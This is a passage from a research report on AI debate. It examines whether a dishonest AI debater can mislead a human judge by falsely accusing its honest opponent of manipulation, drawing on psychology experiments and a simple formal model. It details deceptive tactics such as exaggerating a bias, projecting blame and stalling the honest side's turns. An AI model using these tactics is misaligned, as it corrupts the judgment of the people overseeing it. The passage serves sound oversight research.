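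If the result is sound, telling people that a bias is there will lead them to correct for it even when they have not noticed it themselves, and an unwarranted correction could begin this way. Even a conditional warning may offer little protection in a debate, because an accuser who points out how tidy a story is makes the tidiness easy to notice.

Stapel's record makes the result hard to rely on. Levelt (2013), who chaired the inquiry into his work, reported that investigators examined 137 publications and found 55 to be fraudulent, with serious evidence of fraud in another 10. The earliest confirmed case dates from 2004, six years after *The smell of bias*, according to *Levelt* (2012) on the Tilburg University news site Univers. That does not clear the earlier work. Replication Index (2016), a blog that checks the statistics of published psychology, found that 866 of 1,075 test results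 in his unretracted articles were statistically significant. It concluded that the articles show publication bias, which arises when only successful results are published. The experiments by Petty and colleagues and by Strack and colleagues do not depend on his data.

### Testimony that jurors must ignore

Courts often ask jurors to disregard something they have heard, and psychologists have used mock trials to test whether people can. Schul and Goren (1997), in *When strong evidence has less impact than weak evidence*, came closer than Petty and colleagues to testing the correction that a false accusation requires. In three experiments, participants read several testimonies about a car accident, including one from a young witness. Schul and Goren varied how convincing this testimony was by changing the witness's confidence, the phrases that hinted at the witness's age, or how unusual the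 defendant's actions were. They then told some participants to ignore it.

Participants who used the testimony gave higher ratings of guilt when it was strong than when it was weak. Those told to ignore it rated the defendant less guilty after the strong testimony than after the weak. They seem to have lowered their ratings more when the witness was more convincing. An honest debater with a very persuasive case could be penalized in the same way, because the judge would take its persuasiveness as a sign that she had a lot to correct for.

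It is less clear that these participants overcorrected. Schul and Goren wrote that people who ignored strong testimony "overadjust". But in a later review, *Coping with invalid messages by increasing or decreasing processing complexity*, Schul (2004) described the same result as more successful discounting of the strong testimony. Comparing the weak and strong versions can't distinguish between these descriptions. Suppose jurors who never read the testimony would put the defendant's guilt at 50 out of 100. If those told to ignore it say 55 after the weak version and 50 after the strong one, they have corrected too little for the weak testimony and exactly enough for the strong. If they say 50 and 45, they have overcorrected for the strong. In the priming experiment, the two influences pushed in opposite directions, so a reversal required overcorrection. Here both versions of the testimony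 push towards guilt, so only a comparison with jurors who never read it could show whether participants overcorrected.

Some studies did include that comparison. Strack and colleagues describe a mock trial from 1980 in which jurors read incriminating evidence and then learned that it was invalid. They judged the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen the evidence. *Overcorrection* (2004), an article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, reports a similar result from hiring. One job candidate had two positive letters of recommendation. Another had two positive letters and a negative one, which later turned out to be irrelevant. Participants preferred the second candidate, although the remaining evidence was the same for both.

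In each of these studies, people had to set aside something unfavourable and ended up too favourable. Schul likewise reports that jurors tend to ignore negative messages successfully but positive ones poorly. If debates follow the same pattern, the harm a false accusation does to an honest debater depends on what that debater is arguing. In the hospital debate, it argued that the software had made no difference. That claim is unfavourable to the software, so a manager who corrected for it would lean towards the software. The same accusation might do less harm to an honest debater defending a product that works. But the studies do not seem to have been designed to test this, and people may not judge software the way they judge a person's character.

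People can overcorrect even if they estimate a bias accurately. Schul explains this with the example of a hiring committee that has read two letters about an applicant, one calling him lazy and the other calling him too competitive. From the two letters together, the members conclude that he would cheat to get ahead. Then they learn that the letter about competitiveness is unreliable. When they try to suppress everything they concluded from it, they may also suppress some of what they concluded from the letter about laziness, which is still valid.

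Schul and Mayo tested a similar case in 1999, using a valid and an invalid message about two different faults. When the messages came from different sources, participants discounted the invalid one by about the right amount. When both came from the same source, participants also gave too little weight to the valid one, and judged more favourably than people who had read only the valid message. Schul attributes this to people connecting messages more closely when they come from one source.

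An honest debater supplies both its evidence and the framing the accuser complains about, so its judge is in the same position as the participants who had a single source. Even if the hospital manager had known how much tidy stories usually sway her, she would have found it difficult to discount this one while giving the comparison between the two hospitals its full weight, because she had understood the comparison through the story.

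### How often people overcorrect

Reviewers disagree about how common overcorrection is. *Overcorrection* claims that people who receive information and then have to subtract it "systematically tend to overcorrect". Schul finds more mixed results, as Wilson and Brekke did for warnings about bias. In several mock trials he reviews, jurors who had to disregard invalid testimony judged about the same as jurors who had never read it. He counts the 1980 trial among these, which suggests that the overcorrection Strack and colleagues found there may have been small.

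In other experiments, people corrected far too little. Schul describes a 1975 study in which researchers told students that they had done well or badly on a task, then explained thoroughly that the feedback was invented. The students still judged their abilities by that feedback.

A single rate of overcorrection would be hard to apply to debate, because the amount depends on the task. Schul thinks jurors do well because a trial warns them from the start that witnesses may lie, while students who receive feedback from an experimenter have no reason to be suspicious. If he is right, judges in AI debate should resemble jurors, since they know that each side wants to win. Schul also reports that suspicious readers take longer to read and consider more than one interpretation. But in an experiment reported in *When warning succeeds*, an early warning helped people ignore invalid information only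 if they were reminded while reading. An accuser in a debate could supply such reminders by repeating the charge every turn.

Jurors' success at disregarding evidence also tends to be limited to the verdict. In Schul and Manzury (1990), *The effects of type of encoding and strength of discounting appeal*, mock jurors ignored invalid testimony when they judged the defendant's guilt, but it still affected how aggressive and likable they thought the defendant was. They apparently corrected only the judgment they considered their job. Similarly, the students in the first experiment by Petty and colleagues corrected their opinion of the proposal but not their ratings of the arguments.

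The jury studies offer little reassurance about false accusations. Many jurors discounted by about the right amount, but the testimony in those studies was invalid, so ignoring it completely was the correct response. A false accuser asks the judge to discount sound evidence. The real bias *b* in the formula from the previous section is then zero, and any discount is an error. A judge who believes the accusation and follows instructions as well as these jurors did will disregard the honest debater's best evidence, even without a tendency to overshoot.

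The size of that danger depends on how readily people comply, and newer evidence on this includes verdicts as well as ratings. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) argue in *Intentionally Biased* that people can often ignore information when they want to, and usually fail because they think the information is helpful. With 571 participants, they repeated and extended a 1997 mock trial. The case against a man accused of two murders was weak apart from a recorded phone call in which he confessed. When the trial judge said the recording was unreliable, many participants voted not guilty. Guilty votes were much more common when the judge instead said the police had recorded the call without a warrant, presumably because an illegal recording can still be accurate. They fell when the judge also explained what would follow from allowing searches without warrants.

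Schul reports the same difference across several earlier studies, in which people discounted evidence more fully when the reason cast doubt on its truth than when the reason was only procedural. An accusation of manipulation is the first kind of reason, because the accuser is telling the judge that the case seems stronger than it is. The participants who heard that the recording was unreliable had to take the trial judge's word for it. If the trial judge's statement had been false, they would have had the same reason to set the confession aside, and their votes would probably have moved just as far.

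## Whether a rival's accusation works like a neutral warning

In AI debate, the warning comes from a debater that wins if the judge believes it. The trial judge who told mock jurors that a recorded confession was unreliable, and the researchers who asked students to set aside their feelings about a speaker, had nothing to gain from the judgments that followed. Premise 3 is that a rival's accusation triggers corrections anyway. Judges probably discount what a rival tells them, but a rival can also tell them things that a neutral party would leave out.

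### What an accuser can supply

Researchers who study correction usually ask people to be fair, and sometimes identify the source of bias. They let people decide the direction and size of the correction, because they want to study the lay theories people use to do so. An accuser, by contrast, can supply claims at every step of the flexible correction model, including which way and how much to correct.

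| What the judge needs | What researchers usually supply | What the accuser could supply in the hospital debate |
|---|---|---|
| A reason to look for bias | A request to judge fairly | A claim that the opponent is manipulating her |
| A likely source | The speaker or an earlier task | The tidiness of the story about the two hospitals |
| A direction and size | Nothing | A claim that she would have believed in the software without that story |
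| Pressure to adjust | A single request | A reminder every turn, and a hint that a fair judge would change her mind |

By supplying a direction and size, the accuser in effect writes the judge's theory of bias for her. Suppose the judge's own estimate of the bias is *c*₀ and the accuser claims that it is *a*. If she gives the accuser's claim a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the correction she makes is

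*c* = (1 − *w*)*c*₀ + *wa*

The hospital manager began at 80% confidence, or 1.39 in log odds. Suppose she thinks tidy stories usually add 0.5 to her log odds, and the accuser claims this one added 3, which would put her corrected confidence at only about 17%. If she gives the claim a weight *w* of 0.2, she subtracts 1.0, stays at 60% and still rules correctly. At a weight of 0.4, she subtracts 1.5, drops to 47% and rules for the software. The verdict changes once *w* passes about 0.36, so the accuser can win even if she trusts her own estimate more than its claim.

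A neutral warning that doesn't say how large the bias is leaves the judge with *c*₀, and does little harm if her lay theory is accurate. By exaggerating the bias, an accuser can mislead even a judge with an accurate theory. But an absurd claim would lower *w*, so the accuser's best choice is probably to claim the largest bias that the judge will still find plausible.

### Three effects on the judge

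The judge might also trust the accused debater less, or read its arguments more closely, without subtracting anything. These two responses affect an honest debater differently.

When the manager corrects for bias, she lowers her confidence by the amount of bias she believes there is, however good the arguments are. If she trusts the debater less, she gives less weight to everything she has accepted on the debater's word, including claims unrelated to the accusation. She might begin to doubt the waiting times at the neighbouring hospital, although the accuser never disputed them. She would also give less weight to the honest debater's reply.

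Closer reading can help an honest debater with strong arguments, because the manager may notice that the accuser has offered no other explanation for the equal fall in waits. But AI debate is meant for questions the judge cannot answer alone, so closer reading may not help her much on the hardest ones.

An experiment could separate the three effects by giving some judges strong arguments and others weak ones, then having a rival accuse the debater who made them. If judges read more closely, the accusation should widen the gap in their confidence between strong and weak arguments. If they correct, confidence should fall by about the same amount for both. If they lose trust, they should also become more doubtful of the debater's claims on an unrelated question. Petty and colleagues used a similar design, but with a researcher's instruction instead of an accusation.

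### Accusers who shift the blame

Rucker and Pratkanis (2001), in *Projection as an Interpersonal Influence Tactic*, studied accusers who had something to gain, namely people who accuse others of their own misdeeds. A dishonest debater would be doing this if it manipulated the judge and then accused its opponent of manipulation.

In their first experiment, 58 students watched a video of three people playing a game. In each of 12 rounds, every player promised to cooperate and then secretly chose whether to do so. A player who competed while the others cooperated scored two points and the others scored none. The final scores of 20, 4 and 4 showed that someone had been breaking the promise, but the students did not learn who. In one version of the video, Player B looked annoyed halfway through and asked which of the others was lying, then complained again at the end. The other version left this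 out.

The second experiment, with 43 students, added a reason to distrust the accuser. Before watching, the students read questionnaires that the players had supposedly filled in. For half the students, Player B's answers showed that he cared about winning and might play competitively. The table gives the average guilt ratings, which combine dishonesty and competitiveness on a nine-point scale, first without the accusation and then with it.

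| Version | Player B (accuser) | Player A | Player C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 5.34 → 3.97 | 3.73 → 4.74 | 5.18 → 5.56 |
| Second, B seemed cooperative | 5.53 → 3.50 | 3.37 → 3.80 | 4.05 → 5.88 |
| Second, B seemed eager to win | 7.00 → 5.63 | 3.70 → 4.13 | 4.30 → 4.98 |

The accusation made B look less guilty and the others more guilty in every version. The experiment was too small to show whether suspicion of the accuser weakened the tactic, though Rucker and Pratkanis conclude that it did not. B's guilt rating fell by 2.03 points when he seemed cooperative and by 1.37 when he seemed eager to win. The other two players' ratings rose by an average of 1.13 points in the first case and 0.56 in the second. With only about 11 students in each group, those differences could be chance.

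A debate judge has to name a winner, so the players' ranking is more informative than the change in their scores. When B seemed cooperative, accusing the others moved him from most guilty to least guilty in the students' ranking. When he seemed eager to win, the students still considered him the guiltiest of the three after he accused the others. A judge in AI debate knows that the accuser wants to win, which should give her some of the same protection. But she knows that the accused wants to win too, while these students had a reason to suspect only B.

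The third experiment used a written story about two invented countries, Klarvonia and Pangeria, fighting over a uranium deposit. Sixty students rated who had started the fighting, on a scale from 1 (Klarvonia) to 9 (Pangeria). The average rating was 5.23 when Klarvonia had earlier accused Pangeria of planning an attack, and 4.50 when it had not. Media rumours that Klarvonia was responsible moved the average 0.93 points toward Klarvonia. The accusation shifted blame whether or not students read the rumours, but it did not change their ratings of how moral, respectable, aggressive or justified either country was. If AI debate works the same way, an accusation might hurt the accused debater on the point at issue without destroying the judge's general trust in it.

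In the last experiment, 83 students read about a chemistry exam for which a pupil called Mike had handed out stolen copies. Another pupil, Jack, had taken one and scored 93. Students rated the likelihood that Jack had cheated at 7.67 out of 9. This fell to 6.50 if he told the teacher about the stolen copies before she marked the exam, and to 6.32 if he told her after she had announced her suspicions. His report also raised suspicion of his classmates, even those who had never received a copy. Jack was still rated the most likely cheat on average, as Player B had been when students had reason to distrust him.

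These students also misjudged how accusations work. Rucker and Pratkanis asked what would happen if Mike tried to avoid suspicion by accusing someone else. Of the students who answered, 76.8% expected the teacher to become more suspicious of him, and only 15.8% expected her to become less suspicious. In UC Santa Cruz's *False accusations are a staple of wartime propaganda, expert says* (2001), Pratkanis says that the tactic worked even on people who expected it to backfire. That is likely, since they were a large majority, but Rucker and Pratkanis's paper reports averages for all the students and doesn't separate out this group. A judge who assumes that false accusers usually discredit themselves may not think she needs to be careful.

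These experiments give only partial support to premise 3. Their students rated blame for a misdeed and did not have to correct their own opinion of an argument. The experiments also had no true accusations to compare with the false ones. The students could have been responding sensibly to weak evidence. A player who had kept his promise would have been just as annoyed as Player B, so Player B's annoyance was some evidence of innocence. Jack was telling the truth about the stolen copies, and a pupil who reports a leak may well be less likely to have used it.

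### Politicians who call true reports false

The accusations studied in *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) are closer to those in AI debate because they target true reports. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real politicians' scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Politicians gained more support by claiming that the report was misinformation than by staying silent or apologising.

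The readers knew that the politician had a motive to deny the story, so an accusation can work even when the accuser is self-interested. But the politician's claims worked against written reports and largely failed against video. People seem to have been harder to mislead when they could see the evidence for themselves. In the hospital debate, the manager can look up the waiting times, but she has no similarly direct evidence of whether her own mind is being swayed. However, a politician's supporters may want an excuse to keep supporting him, and a judge in AI debate need not have that loyalty.

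### Warnings that lower belief in the truth

Much larger experiments have tested warnings about misinformation. These experiments show how suspicion affects people's judgment of true statements. The warnings came from a neutral source, though, so the experiments cannot show how people respond to an accusation from a rival.

For *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2021), Clayton, Blair and colleagues recruited 2,994 Americans online in May 2017. Some read a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on one that Facebook had shown its users. Most participants then rated the accuracy of three true and six false political headlines, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). The warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 and of true headlines by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the difference between them could be due to chance, so the warning did not make people noticeably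 better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Specific labels worked better. A tag saying that fact-checkers disputed a false headline lowered its rating by 0.24, and one saying they had rated it false lowered it by 0.34. Neither tag measurably reduced belief in the true headlines. Clayton and colleagues suggest that the general warning may have produced a "tainted truth" effect. Psychologists have found this effect in eyewitnesses, who sometimes overcorrect after a warning about misinformation and then recognise fewer true details.

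The 0.12 fall in ratings of true headlines comes from people who saw the general warning but no tags. Among people who also saw "Rated false" tags on some of the false headlines, the same analysis implies that the warning raised ratings of the true ones by only about 0.02. Perhaps the tags gave people specific headlines to distrust, so they had less reason to doubt the rest. If so, a vague charge that an opponent is manipulative could harm the honest side's other arguments more than a complaint about one paragraph would. The vague charge is also harder to disprove.

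A false accusation against one argument resembles a "Rated false" tag on a true headline. Clayton and colleagues did not test that case, since all their tags were correct. Their results show that people act on a specific charge from a source with no stake, but not how far people would follow a false charge from a competitor.

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each person saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, then rated three true statements and two false ones. The posts contained fact-checks, news coverage of misinformation, or tips on how to read the news. In the American sample, five of the six versions reduced belief in the false statements compared with a control group, by 0.14 to 0.37 points on a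 four-point scale. Four of the six also made people more doubtful of the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points.

One version is especially relevant to manipulation because it taught people to spot slanted reporting instead of false reporting. In the United States it increased doubt about true statements by 0.10, a result on the edge of statistical significance, and did not significantly reduce belief in false ones. In Poland it increased doubt about true statements by 0.16, again with no clear benefit. Learning to look for slant seems to have made these people more suspicious without helping them work out which statements to doubt. The same could happen to a judge who hears that a debater is slanting its evidence.

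None of these effects was statistically significant in Hong Kong, and in the United States all of them had disappeared a week later. The Polish figures should also be read with caution, because the spread of ratings that Hoes and colleagues report is wider than their four-point scale allows. An effect that fades within a week can still matter in AI debate, because the judge usually gives her verdict soon after hearing the accusation.

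### The dispute over misinformation games

Researchers have argued over whether training people to recognise manipulation makes them more accurate or only more distrustful. Much of the argument concerns *Bad News*, an online game in which players spread misinformation to learn six common techniques, including emotional language and discrediting opponents. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing than before.

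In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) pointed out that a player could produce this result by distrusting everything. They reanalysed five earlier studies with a method that separates discrimination (the ability to tell true items from false ones) from response bias (the overall tendency to call items true or false). When the true and false headlines were comparable, *Bad News* and a similar game did not improve discrimination but made players more likely to call any headline false.

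*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists the results of many such experiments. In one by Roozenbeek and colleagues with 1,216 players, discrimination improved by only 0.02 standard deviations, while the tendency to call headlines false rose by 0.37. Iyengar and colleagues had found an improvement in discrimination of 0.45 among 1,002 participants in India, but all of them saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and varied which set came first, they found no clear change in either discrimination or response bias.

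Supporters of the training can reply with *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026). The paper reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants using the same general approach, and concluded that both games and videos consistently improve discrimination. One member of the team, Sander van der Linden, also co-wrote the first evaluation of *Bad News*, so he has a stake in the answer, as do the game's critics.

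Some of the distrust may come from the design of the experiments. The American Psychological Association, in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), notes that people may become more sceptical when a study shows them more false items than true ones. In an experiment by Maertens and colleagues, listed by Seabrooke and colleagues, people who had not played the game also became more likely to call headlines false the second time they took the test. They shifted by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 1.40 for the players, so the test itself may account for part of the change. This explanation fits Clayton and colleagues' experiment less well, because people with and without the warning saw the same mixture of headlines.

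Given the size of the meta-analysis, it is hard to argue that teaching people about manipulation techniques only breeds distrust. The best argument for letting a debater expose its opponent's manipulation would be that a true accusation works like a short lesson of this kind, teaching the judge what to look for. But the games' designers try to teach techniques that are typical of misinformation, whereas a dishonest debater can choose whichever signs fit its opponent, including tidiness or confidence, which will often fit an opponent that is right.

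### When suspicion turns on the accuser

The strongest evidence against premise 3 comes from research on ulterior motives. In *Suspicion of Ulterior Motivation and the Correspondence Bias*, Fein, Hilton and Miller (1990) asked students to infer a writer's true opinion from his essay. People tend to assume that writers believe what they write, even if someone else assigned them the position. The students were much less willing to assume this when they learned that the writer might have been trying to please a professor who held the view in the essay.

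A debater always has such a motive, and an accusation may draw attention to it. The manager might wonder why a debater with no answer to the comparison between the hospitals has started talking about her psychology. If she decides it is trying to distract her, she holds the accusation against the accuser and makes no correction. She might even see the accusation as manipulation, which it is if the accuser knows it is false.

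However, an accuser can use the same kind of suspicion against its opponent. Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson (1997), in *Can the Jury Disregard That Information?*, found that prejudicial news coverage influenced mock jurors even when they were told to ignore it, but not when they had a reason to suspect the motives behind it. A dishonest debater supplies such a reason when it says its opponent built a tidy story to stop the manager from asking questions. Both debaters want to win, so the judge can suspect either one's motives. Which one she suspects may depend on who brings up motives first, though neither experiment tested this.

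### Judges who deny that they were swayed

A judge may believe that a rival's accusation has merit and still refuse to apply it to herself. In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue that people readily see bias in others but deny it in themselves, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. They trace it partly to naive realism, people's belief that they see the world as it is. People with this belief expect reasonable people to agree with them, and tend to blame disagreement on the other person's bias.

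The blind spot also comes from the way people check themselves for bias. When they look inward, they find no trace of it, as Ms. Green's case showed, and they usually find good reasons for their opinion, which reassures them. The hospital manager would find such a reason in the comparison between the two hospitals and keep her confidence at 80%. She would be right to do so, but she would have felt just as reassured if the tidy story had really swayed her.

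The blind spot therefore makes judges less likely to be swayed by accusations, whether true or false. It should protect a judge from false ones most when she already favours the honest debater, because she will tend to see the accuser, who disagrees with her, as biased. This is also when a dishonest debater most needs its accusation to work.

The blind spot does not prevent every correction. In the experiments on likability and priming, many students adjusted their judgments after a mild instruction or reminder, which let them correct as a precaution without admitting that anyone had fooled them. An accuser could do the same by telling the manager that tidy stories affect everyone and that careful judges allow for them. Because the blind spot concerns her view of herself, she can also believe that the honest debater tried to manipulate her and failed. She would then make no correction but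 might still trust that debater less.

### Telling true accusations from false ones

Following accusations is less of a problem if judges follow mainly the true ones. Research on lie detection suggests they may struggle to do this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths without special training or aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

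An accuser who knows that the accusation is false is lying about the opponent. If judges assessed accusations no better than these people assessed other statements, they would believe 61% of the true ones and 53% of the false ones, a hit rate only 8 points above the false-alarm rate. The comparison is rough, because most of those people were judging short statements by strangers and nobody argued the other side, while a debate judge can reread the transcript and hear a reply. Her task is also harder than judging sincerity, because a sincere accuser can be wrong about what influenced her.

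Warning the judge to be on her guard may not make her more accurate. Rucker and Pratkanis describe a 1984 experiment by Toris and DePaulo in which participants interviewed applicants who were either lying or telling the truth about their personalities. Interviewers warned of possible deception judged more applicants deceptive but were no better at identifying the liars.

A judge who became equally suspicious of both debaters may still hurt one more than the other. Suppose the honest debater leads because it has made several true claims that the judge cannot check, while the dishonest one has mostly raised doubts. If she stops taking either debater's word, the honest one loses most of its lead and the dishonest one loses very little. The opposite would happen if the honest debater relied on evidence she could check herself, as it did with the waiting times at the two hospitals.

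## When accusations help the truthful side

Exposing manipulation can help the honest debater even if judges are not very good at telling true accusations from false ones. A small model, built for this report, illustrates how good they need to be. None of its numbers come from an experiment.

### The model

The judge's lean is positive when she favours the honest debater and negative when she favours the dishonest one. She rules for the honest debater if her lean is above 0. Based on the merits of the case, her lean is 1, which is about 73% confidence in the true answer if the lean is in log odds.

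The dishonest debater manipulates the judge in a fraction *q* of debates. Manipulation lowers her lean from 1 to −1, so she is as confident in the false answer as she would have been in the true one. The honest debater never manipulates her, so every accusation against it is false. If the judge acts on an accusation, her lean moves 1.5 against the accused debater, about as far as the hospital manager's moved. In the formula *J* = *m* + *b* − *c*, manipulation changes *b* and accusations change *c*.

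The table gives the results when *q* is 0.3 and the judge acts on every accusation.

| Who makes accusations | Lean without manipulation (70% of debates) | Lean with manipulation (30% of debates) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | −1 | 70% |
| Only the honest debater, and only true ones | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| The dishonest debater always, the honest one only true ones | −0.5 | −1 | 0% |
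| Both always | 1 | −1 | 70% |

When debaters make only true accusations, exposing manipulation works as Irving and colleagues hoped. The judge removes only 1.5 of a bias of 2, but that is enough to bring her back to the right answer.

If the dishonest debater always makes an accusation, the judge gets every verdict wrong. In the 70% of debates without manipulation, the honest debater has nothing to accuse the other of, so the false accusation pulls the judge's lean down to −0.5. In the other 30%, the honest debater's true accusation and the dishonest debater's false one cancel out, and the manipulation decides the verdict.

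If both debaters always accuse each other, the accusations cancel in every debate. One moves the judge's lean up by 1.5 and the other moves it down by 1.5, so she ends where she would have been without them. Exposing manipulation then does nothing to stop it. The honest debater still does far better than when it accused only truthfully, and all of this improvement comes from debates in which its own accusation is false.

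### Judges who act on only some accusations

Real judges probably ignore many accusations. Let *h* be the hit rate, the probability that the judge acts on a true accusation, and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that she acts on a false one. Assume for now that these decisions are independent.

Suppose again that the dishonest debater always makes an accusation and the honest one makes only true ones. Without manipulation, the honest debater wins if the judge ignores the false accusation, which has probability 1 − *f*. With manipulation, it wins only if she acts on its true accusation and ignores the false one, which has probability *h*(1 − *f*). Weighting these by how often each kind of debate occurs gives

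accuracy = (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + *qh*(1 − *f*) = (1 − *f*)(1 − *q* + *qh*)

If nobody could make accusations, the judge would be right in a share 1 − *q* of debates. Accusations therefore improve her verdicts only if

*f* < *qh* / (1 − *q* + *qh*)

The rarer manipulation is, the more selective a judge must be for exposing it to be worthwhile. This is because a true accusation can rescue the verdict only in a debate with manipulation, while a false one can spoil the verdict in any debate the honest side would otherwise win. With a hit rate of 80%, the limit on false alarms is about 26% if the dishonest debater manipulates the judge in 30% of debates, but about 8% if it does so in only 10%.

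Untrained judges may not be nearly selective enough for accusations to help. As a rough comparison, the lie-detection studies that Bond and DePaulo reviewed suggest a hit rate of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 53%. At *q* = 0.3, these rates would give 41.5% correct verdicts, against 70% with no accusations. The dishonest debater would have to manipulate the judge in about 65% of debates before accusations increased the share of correct verdicts.

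### Why the honest debater would learn to accuse falsely

A more discerning judge might have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. At *q* = 0.3, she reaches the right verdict 65.8% of the time if the honest debater makes only true accusations, and 72.1% of the time if it makes an accusation in every debate.

The extra 6.3 points come from debates without manipulation in which the judge acts on both false accusations. In these debates, the honest debater's accusation cancels its opponent's and prevents a wrong verdict. They make up (1 − *q*)*f*² of all debates, or 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3. Nothing changes in debates with manipulation, because the honest debater was already making an accusation.

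Training rewards debaters for winning, so it would push the honest debater to make false accusations too. The judge's accuracy would rise to slightly above the 70% she achieves without accusations, but only because the honest debater had learned to mislead her about its opponent. A knowingly false accusation is manipulation, so the opponent's complaints could then be true, a possibility the model leaves out.

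### Stronger cases, missed manipulation and wasted turns

The results depend on how strong the honest debater's case is. If the merits put the lean between 1.5 and 2 (82% to 88% confidence), a false accusation alone cannot overturn the verdict, but a true one can still undo the manipulation. With the same discerning judge, accuracy rises to 86.8%, compared with the 70% she would reach without accusations. If the merits put the lean below 0.5, a true accusation is too weak to correct the verdict and a false one can still overturn it, so accuracy falls to 49%.

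The model also assumes that the honest debater notices every manipulation. If it notices only half, an 80% hit rate is effectively 40%, because the judge can't act on accusations that are never made. The limit on false alarms at *q* = 0.3 then falls from 26% to about 15%.

Whether the judge assesses the two accusations independently matters less. She might instead act on both or neither, or pick one to believe. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, acting on both or neither lowers her accuracy from 65.8% to 64% at worst. Picking one raises it to 70% at best, which is no better than she would do without any accusations.

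Accusations also take up time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes how a dishonest debater can stall. In its model, debaters reveal facts one at a time to a judge with limited patience. The dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem that seems to ruin its opponent's case, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely fact that solves it. In a worse version, a single objection takes several turns to answer. A false accusation of manipulation could use up the honest debater's turns in the same way, even if the judge eventually rejects it. If the accusation came in the final turn, the honest debater could not reply.

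### A judge who follows Bayes' rule

A judge in the model moves her lean by 1.5 whenever she acts on an accusation, however often debaters make false ones. A Bayesian judge would change her belief according to how much more likely an accusation is when the opponent is manipulating her than when it is not. Suppose a debater makes an accusation with probability *t* in the first case and *u* in the second. Hearing it should change the Bayesian judge's log odds that the opponent is manipulating her by ln(*t*/*u*). If debaters always accuse each other, *t* and *u* are both 1, so the change is zero and she ignores the accusation.

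The judge can even treat an accusation as evidence against the accuser. Suppose she knows that the dishonest debater always accuses its opponent of manipulation, and the honest one does so only when it is true. If only one debater makes an accusation, it must be the dishonest one, so she rules against it. If both do, the honest debater's accusation is true, so whichever debater she favours must have manipulated her, and she rules against that one. She gets every verdict right, while a judge who acts on every accusation would get every verdict wrong in the same situation.

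A dishonest debater would not keep making accusations in a pattern that gives it away, because it can do better by copying its opponent. In the model, the judge leans against the honest debater only when she has been manipulated, so an honest debater that makes only true accusations accuses exactly when it is behind. The dishonest debater can copy this by accusing only when it is behind. The trailing debater then accuses the leading one in every debate, and the judge learns nothing from the accusation. She follows her original lean and is right 70% of the time.

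The dishonest debater can copy any other rule in the same way, by doing what the honest one would have done. The judge can always keep her 70% by ignoring accusations. So if *q* stays at 0.3, and accusations carry no penalty and can't be checked, a Bayesian judge neither gains nor loses by hearing them.

Economists call messages that are free to send and impossible to check "cheap talk". In *Lecture 4*, slides for an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) explains that any cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. If a speaker's interests are exactly opposed to the listener's, no equilibrium leaves either of them better off than babbling does.

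Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to entire AI debates in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* They argue that when two debaters compete to persuade a judge, a babbling equilibrium always exists, so competition alone does not guarantee that even a Bayesian judge will learn anything. They add that this worst-case result is compatible with experiments in which debate helped, and that real judges, who are not Bayesian, can end up worse off than if they had heard no debate.

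### What a rough check is worth

A Bayesian judge can gain from accusations if she has evidence the dishonest debater cannot copy. Suppose she can check each accusation with a test that confirms 80% of true ones and 30% of false ones. In the model, manipulation always puts the dishonest debater ahead, so she needs to check only accusations against the leading debater.

At *q* = 0.3, the check confirms a true accusation in 24% of debates (0.3 × 0.8) and a false one in 21% (0.7 × 0.3). A confirmed accusation is therefore true about 53% of the time, which is just enough for her to change her verdict. Her accuracy rises to 73%, compared with 65.8% for the judge who has the same error rates but also acts on accusations from the leading debater.

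At *q* = 0.1, a confirmed accusation is true only about 23% of the time, so the Bayesian judge keeps her original verdict and is right in 90% of debates. A judge who acted on confirmed accusations would do worse than one with no way to check them. The Bayesian judge avoids this mistake only because she knows how rare manipulation is, and an actual judge may have no reliable way to find out.

### Interested speakers and credulous listeners

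Cheap talk can be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an adviser who knows more than the listener but wants a somewhat different decision. They showed that the adviser reports only a range that contains the truth.

For example, suppose an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The listener wants to guess it exactly, but the adviser wants her guess to be 0.1 too high. If she trusted exact figures, the adviser would exaggerate them. But according to a formula in Wolitzky's slides, the adviser can credibly report whether the number is above or below 0.3. She then guesses the middle of the reported range, either 0.65 or 0.15. If the number is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like her to guess 0.4, and both of her possible guesses are 0.25 away from that, so lying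 gains nothing. If the adviser wanted her guess to be at least 0.25 too high, even this rough report would not be credible.

A dishonest debater does not share the judge's interests, because it tries to win regardless of the truth. The honest debater aims for the verdict the judge would want, but its opponent can use the same words, so she cannot rely on an accusation just because one debater shares her interests.

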